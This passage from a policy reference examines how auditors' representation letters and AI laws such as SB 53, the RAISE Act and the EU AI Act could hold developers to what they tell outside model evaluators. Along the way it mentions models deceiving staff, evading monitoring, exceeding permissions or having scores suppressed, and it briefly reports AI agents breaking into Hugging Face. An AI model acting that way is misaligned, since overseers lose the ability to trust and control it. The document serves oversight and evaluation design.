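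BFS bore a large share of the blame because its managing director had not supervised Leeson, and a reasonably diligent finance director would have prevented or detected the fraud. The judge reduced the damages by a different percentage for each period. The last column applies these reductions to a hypothetical loss of £10 million in each period, before the court's other deductions.

| When the loss arose | Reduction for the company's own fault | Auditors' share of a £10 million loss |
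|---|---|---|
| November 1992 to mid-August 1993 | 50% | £5 million |
| Mid-August to end of December 1993 | 60% | £4 million |
| End of December 1993 to end of April 1994 | 80% | £2 million |
| After April 1994 | Auditors not liable | Nothing |

Deloitte's liability stopped in April 1994 because by then the Barings group had sent Leeson so much unexplained money that its own managers should have investigated. The judge also let Deloitte choose the date for measuring the losses on the secret account, which were lowest on 2 May 1994. According to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), the claim was for more than £1 billion and the judgment for just over £1.5 million. The letters can account for only a small part of that difference, since Jones's failings were among many that counted against BFS.

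Grant Thornton, AssetCo's former auditor, argued in an English court that AssetCo had deceived it by falsely claiming to have provided all the audit information. DWF's *Assetco Plc v Grant Thornton UK LLP* reports that the court rejected this defence in 2019 because a competent audit should have uncovered such dishonesty. The judge applied the reasoning from the 2003 Barings judgment, according to ICLR's *Assetco plc v Grant Thornton UK llp*. The Court of Appeal later cut the damages substantially, but One Essex Court's *AssetCo PLC v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2020) reports that this was because AssetCo had to offset its losses with money it had raised by issuing shares.

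English courts therefore seem unlikely to let an auditor escape liability by pointing to a lie that it should have caught. A company may still recover less in damages if its officers signed the representation letter carelessly.

### Does the letter mainly protect the auditor?

The Barings case gives some support to the complaint that auditors collect representation letters to protect themselves. The letter is addressed to the auditor, who writes the first draft, and in Barings the auditor used it against its own client. If a statement is false, the auditor can point to the signature and blame management. An audit firm that sees letters as protection will want broad statements covering anything that might go wrong, even if the signers cannot know whether they are true.

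But the protection appears limited. PwC's request for a signed form in the LCF audit did not prevent a large fine, because the FRC focused on what PwC should have done with the answer. In private lawsuits, auditors have often gained more from general limits on damages. In July 2026, for example, Singapore's highest court struck out a $2.6 billion claim against Deloitte by Hin Leong, an insolvent oil trader. Tay (2026) reports in *Hin Leong's US$2.6 billion claim against Deloitte struck out by apex court* that the court did not consider the company's trading losses reasonably foreseeable when Deloitte took on the work. That limit would apply with or without a signed letter.

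Defenders of the letter argue that it makes management think and leaves a record. The value of the record is easier to show. In Goyal's case, the court could read the exact words he had signed, so nobody had to rely on memories of a conversation about sales terms. The record can also give directors a chance to notice a claim they know to be wrong. The PCAOB's older standard directed auditors to give the audit committee a copy of the letter if management had not done so.

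There is less evidence that these statements make people think. The UK government's view that the section 418 statement focuses directors' minds is a reason for keeping the law, but it is not a measurement of the law's effect. Laboratory experiments on signing provide limited evidence, with mixed results. Executive certification is a more realistic test, but comparing US accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cannot isolate the effect of the signature. The Act also created the PCAOB to inspect auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and it followed scandals that had already made executives and auditors more cautious.

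The threat of punishment probably makes some executives check more carefully, though it can also encourage them to avoid learning about problems. On appeal, prosecutors pointed to Goyal's statement that he "couldn't know about" a memo in which a sales executive questioned how the company had accounted for several deals. They apparently argued that he did not want to learn anything that would make his statements knowingly false. The appeals court disagreed, because the memo did not suggest a breach of the accounting rules. But an executive who did think this way would be responding rationally to a law that punishes only knowingly false statements. Section 418 deals with this better, since it requires directors to state that they have looked for relevant information.

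Protecting the evaluator would be the least valuable use of a letter in AI evaluation, since a developer is unlikely to sue an evaluator for missing a problem in the developer's own training. The evaluator's reputation is at greater risk. A signed letter might tempt the evaluator to publish a confident conclusion because it could blame the developer later, which would make readers no safer.

Those readers might also have trouble claiming compensation. The parent companies of BFS tried to sue Deloitte directly, but Evans-Lombe struck out their claims. Alcock explains that a third party suing over a negligent statement must show that the speaker gave it to that party or an identifiable group, and gave it for the same purpose and transaction for which the party relied on it. A hospital or bank that later used the model probably could not meet these conditions if the developer had addressed its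 letter to one evaluator. The developer might therefore need to make a separate statement to the public, as US executives do when they certify their companies' accounts.

Even then, a developer that honestly misunderstood its own training would commit no offence under rules like these. The signed letter would identify who vouched for the claim and provide a written statement to compare with the facts, but the threat of punishment would do little to prevent the error.

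## What the law asks of AI developers' statements to outside assessors

Section 501 of the Companies Act and SEC Rule 13b2-2 prohibit misleading a financial auditor, but a developer that misleads an AI evaluator about its training breaks neither. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws against some false statements by AI developers, mainly with regulators and the public in mind. No court appears to have decided whether any of these laws covers a private answer to an evaluator.

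### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. It also bans two kinds of false statement, which Mayer Brown (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarise:

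- A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
- A large frontier developer must not make one about whether it has implemented its published framework or complied with it.

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

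The ban doesn't specify an audience, so its plain wording covers an email to METR as well as a system card. A developer could argue that legislators had only public statements in mind, since the ban sits among rules about what companies publish. That argument seems weaker, because legislators could easily have added the word "publicly".

The subject of the statement may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI told METR that it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety functions, which is fairly clearly a statement about managing risk. Its denial that it had put direct training pressure on the chain of thought probably is too, if the company reads the chain of thought to catch dangerous behaviour. But its statement that it had shared its elicitation techniques was about the evaluation, so the state would have to argue that withholding a technique made the model look weaker and thereby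 misled METR about the risk. OpenAI made these statements before SB 53 took effect, but METR received its answers about GPT-5.6 Sol afterwards, in June 2026.

The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement does not qualify. Most of the rules on lying to financial auditors are more lenient toward an honest signer. The difference could matter when a developer accidentally trains on the chain of thought. A developer that denied such training because it had a policy against it might have acted reasonably at first. If it then found one accidental breach and repeated the denial about other models without searching their training runs, it would have a harder time defending itself.

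Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

The attorney general would also have to find out about a private email, most likely from an employee. The California Legislature's bill *Artificial intelligence models* protects employees who report violations of the act if their work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection apparently does not cover an outside evaluator's staff, even if they work in the developer's offices, because they are not the developer's employees.

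California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations ITPro quotes concern the company's culture and a loss of control over models, not what OpenAI told evaluators.

A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives a company worried about making a misleading statement an incentive not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this problem for public documents by requiring companies to publish some information, but it does not require a developer to answer an evaluator's questions. A developer may risk a $1 million penalty under SB 53 for a careless answer, but no penalty for refusing to answer.

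### The signed statement in SB 1047

California came close to requiring a signed statement. SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024, originally required developers to send a new state agency an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or a more senior executive. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false, so critics overstated the risk when they claimed that developers could go to prison for misjudging a new technology. Even so, the sponsors replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024.

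The final bill kept an annual signed statement, now addressed to the attorney general, and added yearly third-party audits starting in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires neither the signed statement nor the audits.

Even under SB 1047, the evaluator would not have received the signed statement. The statement concerned compliance with the law, so it might not have covered elicitation or the chain of thought. But it would have made a named executive responsible for asking whether the company had complied.

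### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, has the same two-part ban and exception as California's law, and also does not specify an audience for the statements. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first.

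The New York law also states that it gives private parties no right to sue, so an evaluator misled by a developer could not use it to claim compensation. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, but it has no equally explicit bar on private suits, as Wilson Sonsini points out.

Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with the state. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a developer that fails to correct false information in the statement can be charged $1,000 a day. The law mostly requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this rule is of little use to someone asking about training.

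Illinois adopted a similar ban in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it has a good-faith exception, the same maximum penalties as New York and no private right to sue.

The EU's rule is narrower but carries much larger fines. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and information. The Commission must specify what it wants and state the fines for a false answer. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

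The word "incomplete" lets the Commission fine a company for leaving something out, without first obtaining a statement that the answer is complete. If a company's lawyers reply for it, the company remains fully responsible for what they supply. But the fine applies only to answers the Commission has requested, so Article 101 doesn't apply if a developer gives the same false answer privately to METR. Outside experts are in a better position when the Commission appoints them under Article 92 to evaluate a model on its behalf, because the Commission can use its own power to request information.

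| Law | Honest mistakes | Maximum penalty | Private answers to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unlawful if unreasonable | $1 million per violation | Probably covered, if about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unlawful if unreasonable | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Probably covered on the same subjects, from 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Possibly covered on the same subjects |
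| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Unlawful if negligent | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not covered |

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry.

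According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. An auditor with this right would depend much less on assurances than METR did in 2025. The law doesn't let the developer decide what is necessary based on its own preference, although the two sides could disagree about what "reasonably" means.

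The audit covers compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls for compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor doesn't assess whether the model is safe. If a developer's framework contains no promise about training on the chain of thought, the auditor may have no reason to ask about it. But most of the auditor's questions will concern compliance with the framework, which the false-statement ban covers. A false answer to an Illinois auditor is therefore more likely to be unlawful than a false answer to an evaluator testing capabilities.

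The reported terms of the act do not require executives to sign a representation letter. But Skadden notes that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the AICPA's rules for auditing accounts, which require a representation letter. The AICPA's separate standards for examining compliance also call for written representations, so an accounting firm would probably ask for a letter under either set. A technical evaluator with no accounting background might read the phrase more loosely, since AI safety has no generally accepted auditing standards.

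California chose a voluntary system instead. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. A California State Senate release describes SB 813 as a framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and must meet requirements for their own expertise and methods. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

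These laws mainly regulate assessors. Because SB 813 is voluntary, a developer that doesn't want to hand over its training records can decline to take part. How much a participating developer has to disclose, and whether anyone must sign to vouch for it, will probably depend on the state's detailed requirements and the developer's contract with the assessor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check this again.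 A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's terms, which require the outside assessor to judge whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". None of the quoted terms specifies what information the company must give the assessor or how far the assessor may rely on the company's word. The executives who signed the Accord made promises about what their companies would do, not statements about a particular model or its training. There is also no penalty for misleading the assessor.

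The board committee could still be useful. An evaluator who finds that a manager's statement contradicts the training records could report it to someone above that manager, as a financial auditor can.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a 3 December meeting with administration officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

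*EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. If the Forum, an industry body, also writes those standards, the audited companies will have more say over them than listed companies have over the PCAOB's.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

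On 12 September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. The published contract terms go beyond the statutes, but evaluators still depend on the company's word in some areas.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reason for the arrangement. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

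- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but they can challenge these in public.
- METR, in the third, has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

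Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture from METR. If METR's conclusions depend on any of these, it still has to rely on Anthropic's statements or leave the question open. METR can publicly criticise a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. ITPro reports that assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months, while Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, agreed to six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual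 property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on "employee discussions and attestation", which comes closest to a representation letter. Under Apollo's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, information from a conversation with an employee can be used as a finding only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

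This rule prevents one engineer's misunderstanding from becoming a published finding and requires OpenAI to take a formal position on the point. The right to disclose a refusal also addresses a weakness in METR's earlier agreements, under which OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions.

But the rule departs from ISA 580 by accepting an attestation instead of proof. It also treats admissions and reassurances alike. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a month, that admission is fairly strong evidence, yet Apollo must still get the employer to confirm it or find other proof. And because the attestation is prompted by something an employee has said, it doesn't by itself give Apollo a statement that the employer has disclosed everything relevant.

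Apollo can at least explain such limits to readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to disclose the conditions of its work as essential to the pilot.

### What contract and fraud law add

Where no statute applies, an evaluator can set its own rules by contract. For example, the developer could warrant that the tested checkpoint is the one it will release, and agree to correct any answer that turns out to be wrong. A developer breaches an unqualified warranty whenever the statement is false, even if the developer was careful and honest. The evaluator would lose that advantage if the warranty included a knowledge qualifier, such as "to the best of the developer's knowledge."

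Damages are a weaker remedy because they normally cover only the evaluator's own loss. If a false answer wastes three weeks of work costing, say, $60,000, the evaluator might recover about that much, but not the losses of people the model harmed. Those people usually couldn't sue under the contract either, unless the evaluator and developer had meant to give them rights under it. A term that lets the evaluator publish a correction and the reason for it may be more useful in practice.

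Contracts can also remove an evaluator's protection. Confidentiality agreements often state that the owner supplies information "as is", with no promise that it is accurate. An evaluator that signs such an agreement and then asks for assurances by email may have no binding promise from the developer.

Fraud law doesn't depend on the contract in the same way. In general, a US claimant has to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of material fact to induce reliance, and that the claimant justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. METR's published list of assumptions would help show reliance. But METR's loss would again be small, and fraud law would not cover honest errors like those in the known chain-of-thought cases.

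A lie to an evaluator could have larger consequences if the developer used it to make money. If a developer deceives an evaluator to get a favourable report, then shows that report to investors while selling shares, prosecutors or investors could treat the lie as part of a securities fraud. They would still have to prove the developer's state of mind.

The law is stricter when the evaluator is part of the US government. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, even if the statement is unsigned and unsworn. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. An engineer who lies to federal staff testing a model could therefore face prison, though the same lie told to METR would probably not be a crime.

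### How confidentiality can hide a false statement

A legal rule against false statements does little if nobody who could enforce it learns of them. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator, in confidence, that it has never trained on a model's chain of thought. The evaluator publishes a reassuring report that mentions "information from the developer" without saying what that information was. A year later, the evaluator finds training records that contradict the developer's statement. If the contract treats both the statement and the records as confidential, the evaluator can't quote either. It may be able to withdraw its report, but readers would have to guess why.

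The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator's employee could rely on this immunity to report a developer's false statement to California's attorney general. The immunity doesn't cover telling the public, and it's less useful if the false statement broke no law.

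Even in Illinois, the state might not see the full record. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports, and notes that auditors must follow the developer's confidentiality requirements. Developers must keep the unredacted reports for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards, so a prosecutor who already suspected wrongdoing could presumably seek them through a court.

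Developers have reasons for secrecy other than hiding lies, and an evaluator that couldn't promise confidentiality would learn much less. Confidentiality clauses become a problem when they cover everything the developer says. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks. An evaluator could agree to keep a training method secret but insist on the right to report that a statement about it was false.

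### Which statements carry consequences

By December 2026, a developer faces clear legal consequences for misleading the European Commission in reply to a formal request, or for knowingly lying to a US federal evaluator. A false answer to a private evaluator is probably unlawful in California if it concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's framework and was dishonest or unreasonable. Evaluators shouldn't rely on this interpretation until a court confirms it.

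Evaluators often ask about elicitation, the tested checkpoint and contaminated test questions. California's SB 53 may not ban false statements about these topics unless the state can connect them to catastrophic risk. If the ban doesn't apply, a false statement has legal consequences only if the evaluator negotiated a warranty or can prove fraud and a loss. SB 53 also allows reasonable mistakes about catastrophic risk, and no US statute described here requires a developer to answer a private evaluator that it hasn't hired for a required audit.

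The AI statutes also penalize companies, rather than individuals, for false statements. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can go to prison, but one who signs a false assurance to a private AI evaluator risks personal punishment only under general laws, such as those against fraud.

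## A representation letter for a frontier model evaluation

Few laws clearly cover what a developer tells a private evaluator, so the developer's commitments depend largely on the wording the two sides agree on. Brundage and colleagues already count written representations among the inputs to an AAL-1 audit. METR's table of OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the closest thing in use to a draft letter.

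Other recent guidance mostly concerns what evaluators should tell their readers. The list in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* covers the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. It comes from *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI hopes will inform emerging standards. Evaluators would need the developer's help to complete the list, but little on it would lead them to ask how the developer trained the chain of thought. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has also published a best-practice document for outside evaluators.

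### Two alternatives to ISA 580

ISA 580 applies to audits of accounts. For assurance on most other subjects, such as whether a company has complied with a regulation, accountants use ISAE 3000, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. The details here come from the 2013 text.

Paragraph 56 of ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner, the person doing the assurance work, to request two written representations. In one, the company states that it has provided all the relevant information it is aware of. In the other, it confirms how it measured the subject against the engagement's criteria. The practitioner requests further statements if they are needed to support other evidence. For material matters, the practitioner must compare the statements with other evidence and consider whether the signers are likely to be well informed.

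Critics of using the audit model for AI can point out that AI has no equivalent of accounting standards, so a developer has nothing to state compliance with. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed auditing criteria. A finance director, by contrast, confirms that the accounts follow named rules. Even the smaller items in the ISA 580 specimen letter cite a standard. In *Written Representations*, the copy issued by the Pacific environmental organisation SPREP, the statement about lawbreaking cites ISA 250 and the one about related parties cites ISA 550.

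ISAE 3000 offers a partial answer, because its criteria don't have to come from an official rulebook. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. Before testing, an evaluator and a developer could agree that a model crosses a warning threshold if it solves 20 of 40 computer-intrusion tasks, then publish that threshold so the letter can cite it. But a developer with a say in the tasks may prefer very hard ones, which make its model look safer. Readers also can't easily compare results from two evaluators who used different tasks, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) attributes to the lack of technical standards. Better letters won't fix that, so some organization has to set common criteria.

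ISAE 3000 also suits AI evaluation because it allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject. An evaluator could report on a model's hacking ability and decline to conclude on its honesty. The standard has no automatic disclaimer like the one in ISA 580. If a statement is missing or unreliable, the practitioner discusses the problem with the company, reconsiders the signers' integrity and decides how the problem affects the conclusion.

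Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", which could mislead readers because ISAE 3000 uses the same name for the lower of its two assurance levels. At both levels, ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner without sufficient appropriate evidence to qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw. An AAL-1 evaluator that relied on unchecked statements therefore shouldn't tell readers it had provided limited assurance in the accountants' sense.

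SOC 2 reports offer another model. A company that handles other firms' data, such as a payroll or cloud provider, gets one to show customers that it has suitable controls over security, confidentiality and similar matters. According to *Management assertion*, a glossary entry by the compliance vendor Agency, management signs an assertion that the description of its system is accurate and its controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, management also asserts that the controls worked effectively. The auditor gives an opinion on this assertion. The US Department of Labor (2022) lists management's written assertion among the components of a Type 2 report, so customers can read it.

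The auditor also obtains a representation letter. AICPA's *Illustrative Management Representation Letter* (2022) is a sample for SOC 2 work, in which US standards require the auditor to request written representations. Customers can read management's claims in the assertion, while the letter supports the auditor's work. Financial audits separate the published accounts from the letter in the same way.

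AI evaluators would benefit from copying the published assertion. A signed public page would have given METR's readers OpenAI's exact words. Unified Compliance, a catalogue of compliance rules, also cites a SOC 2 guide as requiring management to have a reasonable basis for its assertion, which would be a useful requirement for developers. SOC 2 fits less well as a complete model because it concerns controls, and a developer could run its controls perfectly around a very dangerous model.

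ISAE 3000 therefore seems a better starting point than ISA 580, with the addition of a public assertion from SOC 2. ISA 580 still has the clearest rule on how much to rely on a statement, which is that it is necessary but never enough alone. An evaluator could write that rule into its own terms.

### The specimen letter

The specimen letter below is original to this reference and extends METR's list. No evaluator or developer has adopted it. The chief executive signs the whole letter, and the person named beside each statement also signs that line, so each statement has a signer with authority and one who should know the facts. The letter opens with the knowledge qualifier and has the same date as the evaluator's report.

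| Subject | Statement | Signer for the line | Basis for signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version you tested has the same weights, instructions, filters, tools and settings as the one we will release. Annex 1 lists any differences. | Head of releases | A comparison of both versions' files and settings |
| Access | We have given you every record and interview on the agreed list. Annex 2 lists what we withheld and why. | General counsel | The log of requests and replies |
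| Suppression | In preparing the version you tested, we did nothing that lowers its scores, apart from the safety training in Annex 3. | Head of training | A review of training goals and settings against a checklist |
| Chain of thought | At no stage of training could anything that scored this model, or the models we built it from, read the chain of thought. Annex 4 lists exceptions and describes our search for them. | Head of training | An automated scan of every run, and samples read by someone outside the team |
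| Elicitation | We have given you working code for every method we know of that adds five percentage points or more to a score on the agreed tests, alone or with other methods. | Head of internal testing | Written replies from every team that tests or adapts the model |
| Contrary evidence | We have read your results of [date] and know of no evidence that contradicts them, except as listed in Annex 5. | Head of internal testing | A comparison with our own results, and questions to the staff who produced them |
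| Incidents | Annex 6 lists every case we know of in which this model, or an earlier checkpoint, deceived our staff, evaded monitoring or exceeded its permissions. | Head of security | A search of incident logs and staff reports |
| Planned changes | Annex 7 lists every change to the model, its safeguards or our internal use of it that we plan to make in the next 90 days. | Head of product | Approved plans, and questions to teams that use the model |

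The evaluator keeps a matching schedule of how it will test each statement and when it expects to hear more.

| Subject | Evaluator's check | Threshold for disclosure | Event that requires an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Send both versions the same prompts and compare the pattern of answers | Any difference in weights, and any other difference that could change a score | A new checkpoint, or a bug in the tested one |
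| Access | Compare the list with what arrived | Every item withheld | Someone finds a missing record |
| Suppression | Test a copy without safety training | Anything that lowers a score, deliberately or not | A change to the test version or its settings |
| Chain of thought | Inspect the scoring code and records for the final stage, and sample earlier runs | Every exposure, however small | A new finding from the scan |
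| Elicitation | Try to reproduce the developer's best scores | Five points, counting methods together | Staff find a better method |
| Contrary evidence | Compare the developer's raw scores on similar tests | Any result beyond the agreed warning line, and any written objection from staff | New results from either side |
| Incidents | Interview staff and read monitoring records | Every case of the kinds listed | A new or newly discovered incident |
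| Planned changes | Look at the released model again after 90 days | Any change to weights, tools, filters or permissions | A change of plan |

The checkpoint line covers more than weights because the same weights can behave differently in different settings. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If a developer gives customers a version with web access after the evaluator tested one without it, a statement that "the model is unchanged" would be true of the weights but useless to the evaluator.

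OpenAI told METR it had shared techniques known to improve performance "drastically", and the elicitation line replaces that word with a number. The choice of five points is arbitrary. The words "alone or with other methods" matter more, because small gains can add up.

An evaluator could also ask the developer not to keep its test questions or train on them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the connections that showed the model's reasoning came "without zero data retention", meaning that OpenAI did not promise to delete the prompts and answers immediately. If the questions reached a later model's training data, METR could no longer trust that model's scores on them.

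Most of the checks in the second table use the developer's own records, since few outsiders hold matching ones. The evaluator can test the checkpoint line largely by itself, using the statistical "signatures" that Brundage and colleagues describe, which show whether a tested model matches a deployed one. It can also partly test the suppression and elicitation lines, but it needs access inside the company to check the chain-of-thought and incident lines.

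The letter can help a little here by naming the records behind each statement and requiring the developer to keep them for later inspection. But it can't provide an independent check, which would take deeper access, of the kind Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2 and above, or protected channels for employees to report records they know are wrong.

### How a signer could find out

A head of training may oversee thousands of runs and remember the details of only a few. In the known chain-of-thought cases, the people responsible didn't know what had happened. The "basis for signing" column is meant to address this, but someone then has to establish whether the scan works.

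Many large companies would give that job to internal audit, a team of employees or contractors who examine the company's controls and report to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe what such a team could do at an AI developer. They distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and of governance, meaning who may approve a release and on what evidence.

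Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. They also cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways past a model's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most releases. They judge that audits of systems and governance stay valid longer.

An internal auditor supporting a representation letter would probably do best to examine the scan rather than each model. The auditor could compare the list of scanned runs with the hardware logs, then plant a fault in a small test run by letting the scoring code read the chain of thought. If the scan catches the fault, the head of training has a reasonable basis for relying on the next scan, and on the one after that if nobody has changed the training software. If the scan misses it, the company finds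 out before signing the letter.

Keeping the auditor independent is difficult. In-house staff can see the most sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they work for the company they are judging. Outside contractors are more independent, but the company may show them less. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee lead the audit function and bring in outside specialists who each see only what they need. They also report that Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at AI companies, is concerned that genuine independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

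ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner who uses internal audit's work to evaluate the team's competence, whether its place in the organisation supports its objectivity, whether it works systematically, and whether the work is adequate for the purpose. An AI evaluator could learn most of what it needed to know about the quality of the scan by asking to see the planted-fault test.

Developers have some reasons to set this up anyway. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks adequately. The White House Accord also commits its signatories to internal checks on their monitoring. But Gomez and colleagues' paper is a design study and offers no evidence that an internal audit team at an AI developer has caught an error of this kind. In December 2025, they saw little sign that assurance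 at these companies covered governance across the whole organisation.

A better letter, backed by an internal audit team, can deal with much of the problem of uninformed signers. It helps less with old training runs, because the company may have lost the records that the team would need to scan.

### A hypothetical evaluation

This example is invented. A developer called Larkfield plans to release a model, L4, at the end of June. It hires an evaluator for an AAL-1 engagement of about four weeks, priced at $450,000, the midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000. The evaluator must determine whether L4 can break into computer systems without human help and whether it conceals misconduct when it reasons.

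On 1 June the evaluator and Larkfield sign terms that include drafts of the eight statements, so Larkfield knows what its staff will have to sign. They set the warning line at 20 of 40 intrusion tasks solved. The evaluator also gets the right to report any statement that Larkfield declines to make.

Testing ends on 17 June. L4 has solved 12 of the 40 tasks, and the evaluator has found no concealment in the 300 chains of thought it read. Larkfield's elicitation code works, and the evaluator comes within a point of one of Larkfield's own benchmark scores when using it. This supports the elicitation statement, though it can't show that Larkfield has no better method.

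**The statement Larkfield declines to make.** On 19 June Larkfield signs seven statements but omits the one about the chain of thought. Its head of training explains that L4 was developed from an older model, and that the company has lost some of that model's training records from before January. She offers a narrower statement that a scan of every run since January found no exposure.

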